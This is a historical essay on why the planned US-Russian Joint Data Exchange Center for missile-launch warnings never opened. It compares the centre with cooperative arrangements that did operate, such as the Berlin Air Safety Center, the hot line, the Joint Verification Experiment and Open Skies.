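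The fear had some basis. Podvig (2006) showed in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* that American submarines could fire from waters close to Russia, that their missiles could arrive in 15 minutes or less, and that Russia's radars would detect them late because the radars stand close to the targets they protect. Still, Yeltsin was some way from ordering a launch. The briefcase sends the preliminary command that opens the channels for a launch order. According to Podvig's 2025 account of Soviet procedure, commanders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory.

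American officials worried most about Russia's warning system, which by then left some possible attack routes unwatched. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton promised in a joint statement that each side would continuously tell the other about the launches it detected. They also promised to consider a centre "operated by US and Russian personnel working side-by-side", according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026).

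Officials had done very little to prepare for this. In a 2001 study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, the political scientist John Steinbruner noted that Clinton was facing impeachment, Yeltsin was ailing, and the officials who had to carry out the promise tended to treat it as a symbol. Russia suspended the half-hearted talks in the spring of 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. They resumed after Vladimir Putin became president, helped by the good experience of the temporary centre for the year 2000. By June 2000 Putin and Clinton were deadlocked over missile defence, and Steinbruner thought they turned to the warning centre partly to get round that impasse.

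### What the two governments signed

The centre would have two heads of equal rank. Six crews would take turns, with two Americans and two Russians on each shift. Including managers and technicians, the United States would send 16 people and Russia 81, of whom 50 would be security staff. The governments would share the costs equally.

The exchange of launch data would grow in three phases. In the first, each side would report when it detected a launch of either country's long-range land-based missiles, submarine missiles or, with rare exceptions, space rockets. The second would add the two countries' other ballistic missiles with a range over 1,500 kilometres or a peak altitude over 500 kilometres. The third would add other countries' missiles heading over or towards American or Russian territory, and any foreign launch that might confuse the other side's warning system. The phases had no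 set dates, and the joint commission that supervised the centre had to approve each new phase.

The Norwegian rocket launch did more than any other event to inspire the centre, but under these rules neither side would have had to report it in the first phase, because the rocket was not a weapon and was not going into orbit. Reporting it would have become mandatory in the second phase if the two governments had counted the rocket as American because NASA had helped with the launch, and otherwise in the third. Either side could have reported it voluntarily before then.

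The foreign ministers signed a second agreement on 16 December 2000 that would have dealt with such a rocket better, because it required advance notice. The 1988 agreement on launch notices covered only long-range and submarine-launched missiles. The new one covered space launches and any ballistic missile with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometres, though a government could leave out combat launches. Notice was due at least 24 hours before a launch window of up to four days, and a second notice was due within 48 hours after the launch. The new centre was to handle these notices, so a delay to the building would also delay them.

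### One launch through the centre

Suppose an American submarine off California fires a test missile west over the Pacific. Washington told Moscow about the launch the day before, as the 1988 agreement requires. An American satellite detects the heat of the motor, and officers in the United States turn the data into a short report for the two Americans on shift at the warning centre in Moscow.

The report would give the launch time to the minute, the launch position to within about two kilometres, and the missile's direction in whole degrees. It would identify the missile as submarine-launched and indicate whether there was one missile or several, and where and when it should come down. It would not identify the satellite. The two Russians on the shift would pass the report to their national warning centre, where officers could compare it with the previous day's notice.

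Russian satellites could not detect launches from the Pacific at the time, so in this case the Americans would tell Russia about a launch its own satellites had missed. If the details matched the notice, nobody would need to do anything else.

A harder case would arise if a Russian radar showed a missile that the Americans had not reported. The agreement made resolving such "ambiguous situations" one of the centre's main tasks, but left the joint commission to work out the procedure. The four officers could question each other and call their own headquarters, but none could delay, approve or stop a launch by either country. Each government would decide for itself what to believe.

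### The two unfinished articles

The agreement took effect when the presidents signed it and set the opening for 365 days later, on 4 June 2001, but it left the conditions for starting work unresolved. Article 15 barred all construction, apart from design work, until the governments had brought agreements on liability for damage into force. Article 9 left taxes and customs duties to be settled once the design of the centre was clear.

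Taxes mattered because the two governments were supposed to split the cost equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre cost $20 million, each side had to supply half, and Russia charged a 20% tax on the American half. The United States would then pay $12 million, including $2 million in tax to the Russian treasury. Russia's net contribution would fall to $8 million, making the split 60 to 40.

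The governments also attached the White House's *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (2000). It made every payment depend on the money being available and, where the law required it, on approval by Congress or the Russian government. Any transfer of equipment had to comply with each country's export laws. Such conditions are common, but they meant that either side could fail to provide the money without breaking the agreement.

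### Six years of delay

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and put the project under review, along with much else he had inherited from Clinton. The planned opening date had just passed when he first met Putin that June. The building chosen for the centre stood abandoned on an overgrown plot in Moscow, where local teenagers reportedly went to drink.

That year Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar that the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled their disputes within two months. According to Fox News, Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. American officials knew these issues seemed minor compared with the danger of nuclear war, but they feared setting a precedent that could cause trouble elsewhere.

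Washington had reason to worry about setting a precedent. The two governments were having the same argument about taxes and liability over other projects that American organisations were working on in Russia. If Washington had given way over a small office in Moscow, Russian negotiators could have cited the concession in talks about much larger projects. Concern about those projects may therefore have delayed the centre, even though both governments thought it was worth having.

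In 2006 the two governments settled the liability question for a project to dispose of weapons plutonium. American officials hoped to use the same terms for the warning centre, and one of them said in April 2007 that only "relatively minor" and "resolvable" issues remained. But Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reported a new objection from two Russian officials, who said Moscow would lose interest in the centre if the United States put missile interceptors in Poland, because Russia would then not want to risk revealing sensitive details of its warning system. American officials were surprised, and months later they still maintained that Russia had never told them of such a link.

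Russia was inconsistent about this. In 2007 it also proposed reviving the Moscow centre and opening a second one in Brussels, although according to The Bulletin Online (2007), Washington had no interest. By early 2008 Russia had released the Moscow site, a former kindergarten, for another purpose and offered two other sites.

The delay also hurt the Hague Code of Conduct, under which many countries voluntarily announce their missile and space launches. The United States joined the code in 2002 and promised to begin sending notices once the December 2000 agreement was working, which depended on the centre. Because the centre was not open, the United States had still sent no notices under the code by early 2008. Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reported that Russia stopped giving notice under the code in January 2008, partly because other members were not doing so.

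### The legal talks of June 2008

On 25 June 2008 American and Russian lawyers met at the Russian foreign ministry to discuss liability. Jamison, who had hoped in 2001 for an answer within two months, was deputy head of the American delegation. A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes the meeting.

The Americans proposed a text based on the plutonium agreement. Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russian side, said he doubted that it suited a centre with no nuclear material, and asked what damage they had in mind. The Americans suggested a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, an accident in the car park, and a design fault that made a terrorist attack on the building more harmful to its neighbours.

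Bavykin did not expect Russia to sue the American government over a building site. After some resistance, he accepted that the two states would waive claims against each other, along with a qualified waiver for American government employees. His superiors still had to approve both concessions.

He would not accept the same protection for American contractors, who he thought should buy insurance and answer to Russian law like anyone else. The foreign ministry could not tell the Duma, the Russian parliament, that private firms would be immune. The Americans pointed out that nearly all the contractors' staff would be Russians working for Russian subcontractors, which the American text did not protect. A single American firm would probably manage the work, so after eight years much of the remaining disagreement about liability concerned one company's legal risks.

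Taxes were also unresolved. A Russian colonel wanted the text to exempt "necessary" equipment and services rather than "any", and to leave contractors out. An American lawyer answered that this could make the United States pay more than its half. The Russian finance ministry was responsible for the matter but had sent nobody to the meeting. The Russians could not come to Washington in July to continue the talks, and in August Russia went to war with Georgia. The State Department sent out its record of the talks on 22 September.

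The cable is the best evidence that a legal dispute and neglect kept the centre from opening. Bavykin said it was important to get the centre working soon, and nobody is recorded as objecting to its purpose, to sharing the data or to working with the other side's officers. Most explanations for the failure of earlier proposals fit the centre poorly. Neither government had to give up weapons and wait for a reward, because both would send data at the same time. The agreement already protected the identity of satellites and radars. One day of talks had settled much of a dispute that had lasted since 2000, which suggests that competent lawyers with clear instructions could have ended it in 2001.

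### The attempts at revival

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev took the project up again in July 2009, when they announced that their experts were "intensifying dialogue" on the centre. On 24 June 2010 they issued a statement about setting up "a mechanism to exchange data" on launches. The 2000 agreement's ten-year term had ended on 4 June. The governments could extend it by five years at a time, but neither seems to have announced an extension.

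By then the Americans hoped that shared warning data would lead to cooperation on missile defence. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) reported that shared control over decisions to fire interceptors did not appear to be under discussion. Even so, a centre for comparing launch reports had become politically risky in Washington because people thought it might lead to limits on American defences. Republican senator Susan Collins passed on fears that the administration was secretly negotiating such limits, and the defence secretary, Robert Gates, had to assure her that it wasn't.

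In May 2010, Collina reported, the United States agreed to tell other countries in advance about most of its missile tests and satellite launches, without waiting for the centre to open. But talks on the centre made little further progress. Alberque and colleagues write that the two governments abandoned the effort after Russia violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The 1988 agreement on launch notices, which needed no new building or joint staff, continued to work.

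### How much the two governments wanted the centre

The opposing reading is that the arguments about taxes and contractors lasted so long because neither Washington nor Moscow valued the centre enough to end them. Governments regularly settle tedious legal questions when they care about the result.

The agreement offers some support for this. Under Article 17, the two sides could amend it simply by agreeing in the joint commission, whose members were mostly to come from the defence ministries. If the bar on construction was the problem, these officials could have removed it or allowed work to start under temporary rules. The Americans had a reason to keep it, since it stopped their contractors from starting work without protection. But a government in a hurry might have accepted that risk for one small building, or paid for the insurance that Bavykin recommended.

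The slow pace of the talks also suggests indifference. At a meeting in June 2007, the two sides agreed that legal experts should study the plutonium terms. A year later the experts were still arguing about what the meeting had decided. By contrast, Obama and Medvedev concluded New START, a far more complicated treaty, only about a year after they first met, because both wanted limits on long-range weapons and the old treaty was about to expire.

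The two governments probably had different reasons for giving the centre low priority. Bush's administration put missile defence first, and Russia saw little point in helping with American transparency while the Americans planned interceptors in Poland. Anonymous Russian officials linked the centre to the interceptors in 2007, but the foreign ministry's lawyers still negotiated in 2008. Moscow may have been using the centre to put pressure on Washington, or Russian ministries may have disagreed with each other.

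The legal dispute and the governments' indifference are hard to separate because each made the other worse. The dispute gave two unenthusiastic governments a respectable reason to do nothing, and the long delay then exposed the plan to quarrels about Poland and Georgia. The legal explanation is strongest for the years before the plutonium settlement of 2006, when negotiators had no agreed model and a bad precedent could have been expensive. After that they had a model, and the slow progress is harder to explain unless the governments lacked interest.

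### Whether officers would have believed the data

Some experts doubted the centre would have been much use. Geoffrey Forden, who wrote the Cato Institute paper on Russia's warning system, thought Russian officers would not rely on American data when relations were tense. He wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own satellites.

A rival's denial may do little to show that an alarm is false. Stanislav Petrov would have had this trouble in 1983 even with an American officer beside him. As a hypothetical example, suppose that after a radar alarm a Russian officer puts the chance of a real attack at 1%. The Americans in the centre report no launch. They would certainly do so if the alarm were false, and he thinks there is a 90% chance they would do so even during an attack, to deceive him. Their report lowers his estimate only to about 0.9%. If a Russian satellite that would miss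 one real attack in twenty also detects nothing, his estimate falls to about 0.05%.

Years of accurate reports about test launches would not entirely solve this problem. They would show that the Americans reported tests honestly, but a government planning a surprise attack would have every reason to do the same until the day it attacked.

Steinbruner expected the centre to be harmless and probably of modest help on ordinary days, but he worried about its effect in a confrontation. The reports would be too crude for commanders to judge how large an attack was or where it was going. For example, rounding the direction to a whole degree can shift a missile's estimated path about 50 kilometres to one side after a flight of 8,000 kilometres. The reports would also leave out how uncertain the measurements were, so officers would have trouble comparing them with their own. He wrote that the centre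 could be "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen" if these gaps made Russian officers suspicious at the worst moment.

He proposed sharing far more, including the output of the sensors and the methods for interpreting it, so that both sides would see the same launch at the same time. He accepted that the United States would lose some secrets and its ability to surprise Russia with an attack, but argued that it would still be safer. This would have made the data more believable by giving up the protection that had made the agreement acceptable to the Americans.

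Podvig objected both to repairing Russia's warning system and to adding data links. He argued that Russia did not rely on the system in peacetime, partly because two kinds of sensor would often have confirmed an attack only 10 to 17 minutes before the first warhead landed. As the system decayed, its operators had learned to distrust it, which made them less likely to act on a false alarm. A sudden repair might increase their confidence more than it improved the system's reliability. More data links could also create new misunderstandings, for instance when one side detected an attack that the other had not reported. He preferred to keep missiles off alert most of the time, without letting the other side know when.

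Podvig's argument depends on Russian officers staying suspicious of warnings in a crisis, and he conceded that Russia seemed at the time to have the option of launching on warning. He also gave little weight to launches that Russia could check against a notice, where an extra report could do little harm. These doubts played no visible part in the 2008 talks, where the lawyers argued about contractors. They may help to explain why so few senior people fought for the centre, since experts disagreed about whether it would help in the situation that mattered most.

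### RAMOS, the joint satellite project

Unlike the centre, another project of the same period, the Russian-American Observation Satellites (RAMOS), already had a team of Americans and Russians at work. They planned a pair of satellites that would observe the same scene from different angles. Sunlight glinting off clouds can hide a missile or look like one, and engineers hoped three-dimensional images would help them design warning satellites with fewer false alarms.

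A. T. Stair, the American chief scientist, first planned for each country to build and launch its own satellite to the same specifications and share only the data, so that neither would expose secret equipment. Stair (2023), in *Memories of Project RAMOS (Russian American Observation Satellites) 1991*, recalls that he cleared the idea with Pentagon security in a two- or three-hour telephone call from an airport lounge. At a meeting in the 1990s, officers of the Russian security service told the visiting Americans that they had broken Russian law by dealing with two secret space organisations and were under arrest. Anatoly Savin, who ran the organisation responsible for warning satellites, helped to talk the officers out of the arrest late that evening. After that, the Americans could work only with him.

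From 1995 to 1999 the teams tested their methods with aircraft and existing satellites. In July 2000, the Pentagon's missile defence organisation changed the plan so that Russia would build both satellites, each carrying American and Russian instruments. According to Drew Ex Machina's *RAMOS*, a history by a member of the American science team, the engineers had to fit their equipment into the same spacecraft while American export rules restricted what they could tell each other about it, and they took years longer than normal to agree on the requirements.

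The joint design nevertheless passed its preliminary review in June 2003. On 6 February 2004 the two teams were meeting in Utah when they learned from a press release that the Pentagon was cancelling the project. The Pentagon had not consulted the Russians. The United States had spent $120 million and expected to need another $550 million. FlightGlobal had earlier reported a planned cost of $344 million for the whole system. The Pentagon cited the delays and the lack of an intergovernmental agreement covering the new design. It said the money could go to better joint projects on missile defence, but none followed.

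Secrecy clearly slowed RAMOS, especially after the redesign, but Stair's first plan had avoided much of the problem. The missing agreement was also a real legal gap, but the Pentagon had made the change that required a new agreement and then used the gap as a reason to stop. The project's historian had worked on it for years and is hardly impartial about its end, but the cancellation fits the view that joint warning was a low priority in Bush's Washington. It is weaker evidence about Moscow's priorities, because the Americans were paying for the whole programme. Even so, Russian support had not been automatic. Aviation Week's *RAMOS dead without Russian support* reported that American officials were waiting for the Russian government to approve the project and would not continue alone.

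## Joint arrangements between rivals that did operate

Russian and American officers watched for missiles together in Colorado five months before the two presidents signed the agreement for the Moscow warning centre. This was one of several arrangements in which Cold War rivals or their successors shared a room, a telegraph line or a nuclear test site without disaster. An optimist can argue from these cases that the famous failures are unrepresentative, because presidents announced the most ambitious plans and the modest ones attracted little attention. Officers of hostile states could work together even while their leaders were threatening each other, if negotiators chose a small task, limited what each side saw and left both governments free to withdraw.

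### Three weeks in Colorado

American officials worried that the date change on 1 January 2000 would cause a satellite, a radar or the supporting electronics to fail and report an attack that wasn't happening. They did not expect it to launch a missile by itself. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst who worked for a congressional committee, told The Washington Times that he found a false report of an attack hard to imagine. He was more concerned that a Russian radar might stop working and leave Russian generals wondering whether the Americans had disabled it as the first strike of a war.

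The permanent centre in Moscow could not be ready in time, so the two governments planned a temporary one at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs, as Scoblic reported in *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia*. Russia then broke off talks because of the conflict in Yugoslavia, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reported that the Americans had to prod the Russians considerably to bring them back. The two defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September 1999, which left less than four months to finish the centre and train its crews. At the meeting, the Russian minister, Igor Sergeyev, said that relations had gone through "serious trials", according to Kozaryn's *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (1999).

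The centre cost $4.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side*. From 30 December, crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators kept watch around the clock. The Jamestown Foundation put the number of Russian officers there over the New Year at 19, and Steinbruner at 18. The crews worked in an office building just inside the base, with a large video display and a red telephone on a secure line to Russia.

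Staff at the American command post under Cheyenne Mountain, 12 miles away, processed the satellite data before it reached the joint crew. The crew received only seven facts about each launch, much the same ones that the Moscow centre was later meant to exchange. The two sides monitored only launches of 500 kilometres or more. If they saw one, they were to consult each other and telephone their findings to Moscow.

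All the sensor data came from the Americans. American officials had wanted to use data from both countries, but an official explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* that the Russians did not want to reveal their system's strengths and weaknesses. Russian officers could pass on information from home only by word of mouth. Russia had also backed away from an earlier proposal to put American officers in Moscow at the same time.

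Relations between the two governments were bad that month. The United States was protesting Russia's war in Chechnya, and President Yeltsin complained in Beijing that President Clinton had forgotten Russia was a great power with a nuclear arsenal. Before midnight on New Year's Eve, Russian troops fired three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya. An American satellite detected them, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999). The Scuds flew much less than 500 kilometres, so the crews were not required to discuss them, and the Russian officers did not have to explain their own army's bombardment to their hosts. Yeltsin resigned the same day, which reportedly surprised both the Russian and American crew members more than anything on their screens.

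The watch was due to end on 15 January. No unexpected missile appeared, and Steinbruner heard that both sides had found the experience very congenial. The officers had shown that they could work together during a quarrel between their governments. But no false alarm occurred, so nobody learned whether Moscow would have believed them in an emergency. Bruce Blair, the expert on Soviet command systems who had testified in 1991, had dismissed the centre beforehand as "just a Band-Aid" that distracted from the decay of Russian control over nuclear weapons.

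American officers hoped to transfer the Colorado centre's procedures directly to the permanent centre in Moscow. But disputes over taxes and liability held up the Moscow centre. The Colorado centre had avoided these because it was on an existing American base.

### Four desks in Berlin

The Colorado centre operated for less than three weeks, at a time when relations were poor but there was no direct confrontation. The Berlin Air Safety Center operated for 45 years in the city where American and Soviet forces were closest to each other.

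In the months after the Second World War, pilots flew more or less as they pleased around Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and there were several near misses. On 30 November 1945 the Allied Control Council, through which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union were supposed to govern Germany together, approved three air corridors to the city from the west. Each was 20 miles wide and reached up to 10,000 feet, according to Cox's *An Effort of Biblical Proportions*. The Berlin Air Safety Centre was meant to keep aircraft from colliding in the corridors and over the city. The four powers established it that December and closed it on 31 December 1990, according to Fandom's *Berlin Air Safety Center*.

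Officers from all four countries worked in one room in West Berlin, day and night. During the 1961 crisis over the city, Time's *The Troubled Sky* said they did so "almost as if the cold war did not exist". The Western officers gave the Soviet officer the flight plans of aircraft using the corridors. He could protest or refuse to guarantee a flight's safety, but he could not forbid the flight.

Unlike the air safety centre, the Allied Control Council had to make its decisions unanimously, so any of the four powers could block them, and the Soviet Union often did. The Soviet military governor walked out on 20 March 1948 and the council never met again, but the air safety centre, in the same building, carried on for another 42 years. The same four governments had created both bodies within months of each other, so they offer a rare comparison of arrangements with and without a veto. The comparison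 is imperfect because the council had to settle the future of the German economy, on which the four disagreed, while all of them wanted to avoid mid-air collisions.

The centre could not prevent every collision. On 5 April 1948 a Soviet fighter doing aerobatics near Berlin struck a British airliner coming in to land, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. The Soviet blockade of the city's roads and railways began in June, and the Western powers supplied 2.5 million people by air. Soviet pilots harassed the transports, but there were no more collisions. Some people thought this was mainly because the British and American commanders had ordered fighter escorts after the April crash, which warned the Soviets that bringing down an aircraft could mean war. The centre was therefore at most part of the reason.

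In later disputes, neither side could compel the other to do much. In 1959 an American officer filed a plan for a transport aircraft to fly to Berlin at 25,000 feet. The Soviet officer protested at once, because Moscow claimed that Western aircraft had to stay below 10,000 feet, and the American shrugged, according to Time's *Ceiling Unlimited*. That April the United States formally rejected the Soviet claim.

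The centre came closest to collapse in February 1962. The Soviet side asked to reserve all altitudes up to 7,000 feet in one corridor for more than three hours, and then up to 7,500 feet in the other two for four hours. The Press' *Soviet "Booking" Of Air Space Defied* (1962) reported that the Western controllers immediately replied that the four-power rules did not provide for such reservations. General Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, told Washington in *Message From the Supreme Allied Commander, Europe* that 20 civil flights had reached Berlin through the first corridor that day and 19 had left, all without interference.

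Norstad was also planning flights to defy any wider Soviet restrictions. But he still wanted the first of these flights to file their plans with the centre at least two hours ahead, so that the Soviets would know exactly what was coming.

The American ambassador in West Germany was gloomier. In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* of 19 February, he warned that the Soviets were building a public case that the centre could no longer keep flights safe. They could then demand that the four powers dismantle it and give East Germany control of the flights. Soviet officers could not forbid a flight, but they could make it seem dangerous enough to reroute, and the ambassador was annoyed that the Western side had already moved four passenger flights out of the altitudes the Soviets had claimed.

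The Soviets never walked out of the centre, although by staying they tacitly recognised the West's right to fly to Berlin. They presumably found the notices valuable, because large numbers of Soviet fighters flew over East Germany and their commanders learned from the centre which Western aircraft to expect. Other countries needed the centre's permission to use the corridors, which gave the four powers a joint authority that none of them would accept over its own aircraft.

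### The hot line and its code tapes

The hot line between Washington and Moscow required much less of the two sides than a shared office, and they set it up quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the United States proposed a direct link on 12 December 1962 and the Soviet Union accepted the following April. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

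The first hot line linked two teleprinter terminals by cable, with a radio circuit as backup. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) gives the terms. The Americans supplied Moscow with four sets of machines that printed English, and the Soviets supplied Washington with four that printed Russian, so each leader could write in his own language. Each government looked after the line on its own territory and promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

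Protecting the messages from eavesdroppers was more delicate, because if either side had installed a cipher machine that it used for its own secrets, the other could have studied the machine and perhaps broken its codes. Both sides used Norwegian machines, which the United States supplied and the Soviet Union paid for. Each machine scrambled messages with random characters from a single-use tape. The risk reduction centres later used the same method with floppy disks.

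Having the machine does not help an eavesdropper break such a cipher. A teleprinter character had 32 possible forms, so a message of ten characters had 32¹⁰, or about a thousand trillion, possible tapes. An eavesdropper who tried them all on the intercepted text would get every possible ten-character message once, and could not tell which was the real one.

Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it planned to send and gave matching copies to the other side's embassy in its own capital. The Americans, for example, gave theirs to the Soviet embassy in Washington. These copies could decode only messages meant for the recipient. A later agreement to modernise the line, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, kept the same way of supplying tapes.

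The hot line has been reliable, but it has not always calmed crises. The two leaders exchanged twenty messages during the Middle East war of June 1967. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and President Johnson moved the American Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, used the line during a war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Miller concludes that the hot line is "simply a conduit". Either leader can ignore it, as both did in the tense weeks before the 1967 war.

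Miller writes that the hotline between Washington and Moscow has operated continuously since it opened. The two governments added satellites in 1978, fax by 1986 and email in 2008.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists worked at each other's nuclear test sites, where the fear of exposing secrets should have been strongest. Until shortly before then, American officials had considered this unthinkable.

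They were trying to rescue a 1974 treaty in which the two governments had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of conventional explosive. The US Senate had not approved it, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to check compliance. The Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from thousands of miles away, which would keep foreigners out. The American government argued that this method could misjudge an explosion's size by as much as 100%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*.

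The Americans preferred to run a cable down a hole a few yards from the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it gets shorter. In a hypothetical test, if the cable lost 20 metres in four thousandths of a second, the shock wave would be travelling at 5 kilometres a second. A larger explosion produces a faster shock at the same distance, so scientists can calculate the explosion's size from the speed. But the method required letting a rival's technicians put sensors beside a nuclear device, and the Soviets would consider it only if it did not reveal how the device worked.

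The two countries settled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would explode a device at its own site while teams from both measured the explosion by both methods. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the agreement on 30 May 1988. Soviet technicians had been working in the Nevada desert since April, and their number grew to 45. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August, 2,020 feet underground, and the second followed in September at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia.

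Many of the agreement's 105 pages set limits on what the visitors could do. An orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers in Nevada, and Americans could enter only by invitation. Another fence protected the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. The United States conducted six other tests while the Soviets were there, and kept them in the site's small town, well away from the explosions.

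Each side could also search the other's luggage. In July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed at Semipalatinsk. American officials blamed the breach on a misunderstanding. The three did not go back, but the experiment continued.

Each side gave the other information it had previously kept secret, including the sizes and locations of five of its past explosions, along with rock cores from its test site. The Americans had never seen Soviet figures for the size of Soviet tests. The experiment achieved its purpose. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, it made possible an agreement on checking the 1974 treaty, which took effect in 1990. Some of the friendships formed at the test sites carried over into the later exchange on warhead security.

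### Open Skies, refused and later accepted

President Eisenhower's Open Skies idea failed when he first proposed it but succeeded later. At Geneva in July 1955, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military bases and allow each other to photograph them from the air. Each could then see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Khrushchev rejected the proposal that evening, saying it would only confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had.

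Khrushchev had reason to object. The day before, Eisenhower had told the British politician Harold Macmillan that the United States would lose nothing, because the Russians already knew where its bases were. The Americans knew much less about Soviet bases and could have used the photographs to choose nuclear targets. The proposal also left out the territory of America's allies, where many of the forces that worried Moscow were stationed. McDonnell thinks Eisenhower sincerely wanted the agreement but also wanted a propaganda victory if the Soviets refused. Over lunch that day, Eisenhower had persuaded the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, to accept the principle of inspection, without mentioning aircraft. After Khrushchev refused, Zhukov had to back away from it.

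McDonnell finds that rivals are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders are thinking years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Open Skies met only the last condition in 1955. A government that refused to let an aircraft take off would have been caught immediately.

The bargain had become more even by 1992, when NATO countries, Russia and several other states signed the Open Skies Treaty. Satellites had been photographing both superpowers' bases for decades, so flights would reveal less that was new. The treaty also opened America's allies to flights. Officers from the observed country flew on board with the visitors, and both sides could have copies of the pictures.

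Regular flights under the treaty began in 2002. The United States later accused Russia of restricting flights over some areas. The restrictions were easy to spot, as one would expect from McDonnell's argument, but spotting them did not save the arrangement. The United States withdrew in response in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021.

### How much power the arrangements gave

| Arrangement | Task | What each side could see | Who could stop it | How long it lasted |
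|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Air Safety Center | Prevent collisions on the way to Berlin | Flight plans | Any of the four powers could leave, but none could forbid another's flight | 1945–90 |
| Hot line | Carry urgent messages between leaders | Only what the other leader chose to send | Either leader, by not sending or not answering | Since 1963 |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Compare ways to measure nuclear tests | The size of one explosion at each site, and data on past tests | Either government, by cancelling its test or recalling its team | Months in 1988 |
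| Year 2000 centre | Check false missile warnings | Seven facts per launch, all from American sensors | Either government, by withdrawing its officers or data | About three weeks |
| Open Skies, 1955 proposal | Guard against surprise attack | Plans of bases and aerial photographs | The Soviet Union refused it | Never began |
| Open Skies Treaty | Build confidence about military activity | Aerial photographs | Any member could leave | Signed in 1992; the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |

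The Colorado centre and the hot line fit the sceptical view that governments tolerated these arrangements because they gave a rival so little power. If the centre had closed on 2 January, neither country would have been noticeably weaker, and Russia had not let the Americans see its data. The hot line also gave a rival little power, because its messages are not binding.

The Joint Verification Experiment is the best evidence that rivals can share access to sensitive systems. It seriously risked secrecy by bringing a rival's technicians within yards of a nuclear device, and it helped bring into force a treaty that limited what both countries could test. The Open Skies Treaty is partial evidence. It required countries to let foreign officers photograph their military bases from the air, but the United States and Russia both eventually withdrew.

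Berlin supports both sides of the argument. Western access to the city was important enough to risk a war over, so indifference to the centre's work cannot explain its survival. But the centre gave the Soviet officer no veto, and the council that gave his government one broke down within three years. None of these arrangements let one rival stop another from using its weapons.

The Joint Data Exchange Center planned for Moscow never opened, although it was almost as narrow in scope as the Colorado centre, would have given neither side any more power over the other's forces, and followed a successful trial run. Keeping a joint project small is therefore not enough to make it work.

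## Which explanation fits the failures best

Each of the four explanations fits at least one failure: disbelief in promises to share later, fear of exposing secrets, the view that separate centres could do the same job, and legal or political neglect. But an explanation also has to fit the arrangements that worked. If governments feared for their secrets just as much before the successful arrangements, for example, that fear can't have been a major cause of the failures.

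The table compares sixteen arrangements. "Worked" means only that an arrangement operated roughly as the two sides had agreed. The table includes Thor, although Britain and the United States were allies, because it is the only arrangement that gave each side a veto.

| Case | When the benefits would come | How much each side had to reveal | Did the other side gain a veto? | Did both sides want it? | Outcome |
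|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Air Safety Center, 1945–90 | At once | Little | No | Yes | Worked |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Later | A lot | No | No; each wanted the other to take the first risk | Refused |
| Open Skies, 1955 | At once | A lot, mostly by the Soviet Union | No | Only the United States | Refused |
| Thor missiles in Britain, 1959–63 | At once | Some | Yes, between allies | Yes | Worked |
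| Idea of coded locks, 1962–63 | At once | Little | No | American officials did; Soviet interest is unclear | Worked, in that Moscow heard the idea |
| Hot line, 1963 | At once | Little | No | Yes | Worked |
| Jointly staffed crisis centre, early 1980s | At once | Some | No | Neither government did | Cut down to separate centres |
| Shared missile defences, 1985–86 | Later | A lot, by the United States | No | Reagan did; Gorbachev did not | Refused |
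| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | At once | Little | No | Yes | Worked |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | At once | A lot, within strict limits | No | Yes | Worked |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | At once | Some; satellites already saw much of it | No | Yes, at first | Worked until both withdrew |
| Complex weapon locks for China and Pakistan | At once | A lot, by the United States | Pakistan feared one, through a back door | China asked and Washington refused; Pakistan was wary | Not supplied |
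| Warhead safety exchange with Russia, 1994–2007 | At once | Some | No | Yes | Worked |
| Year 2000 centre | At once | Little | No | Yes, after American prodding | Worked |
| Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC), 2000–10 | At once, on opening | Little, on paper | No | Both presidents did; few officials pushed for it | Never opened |
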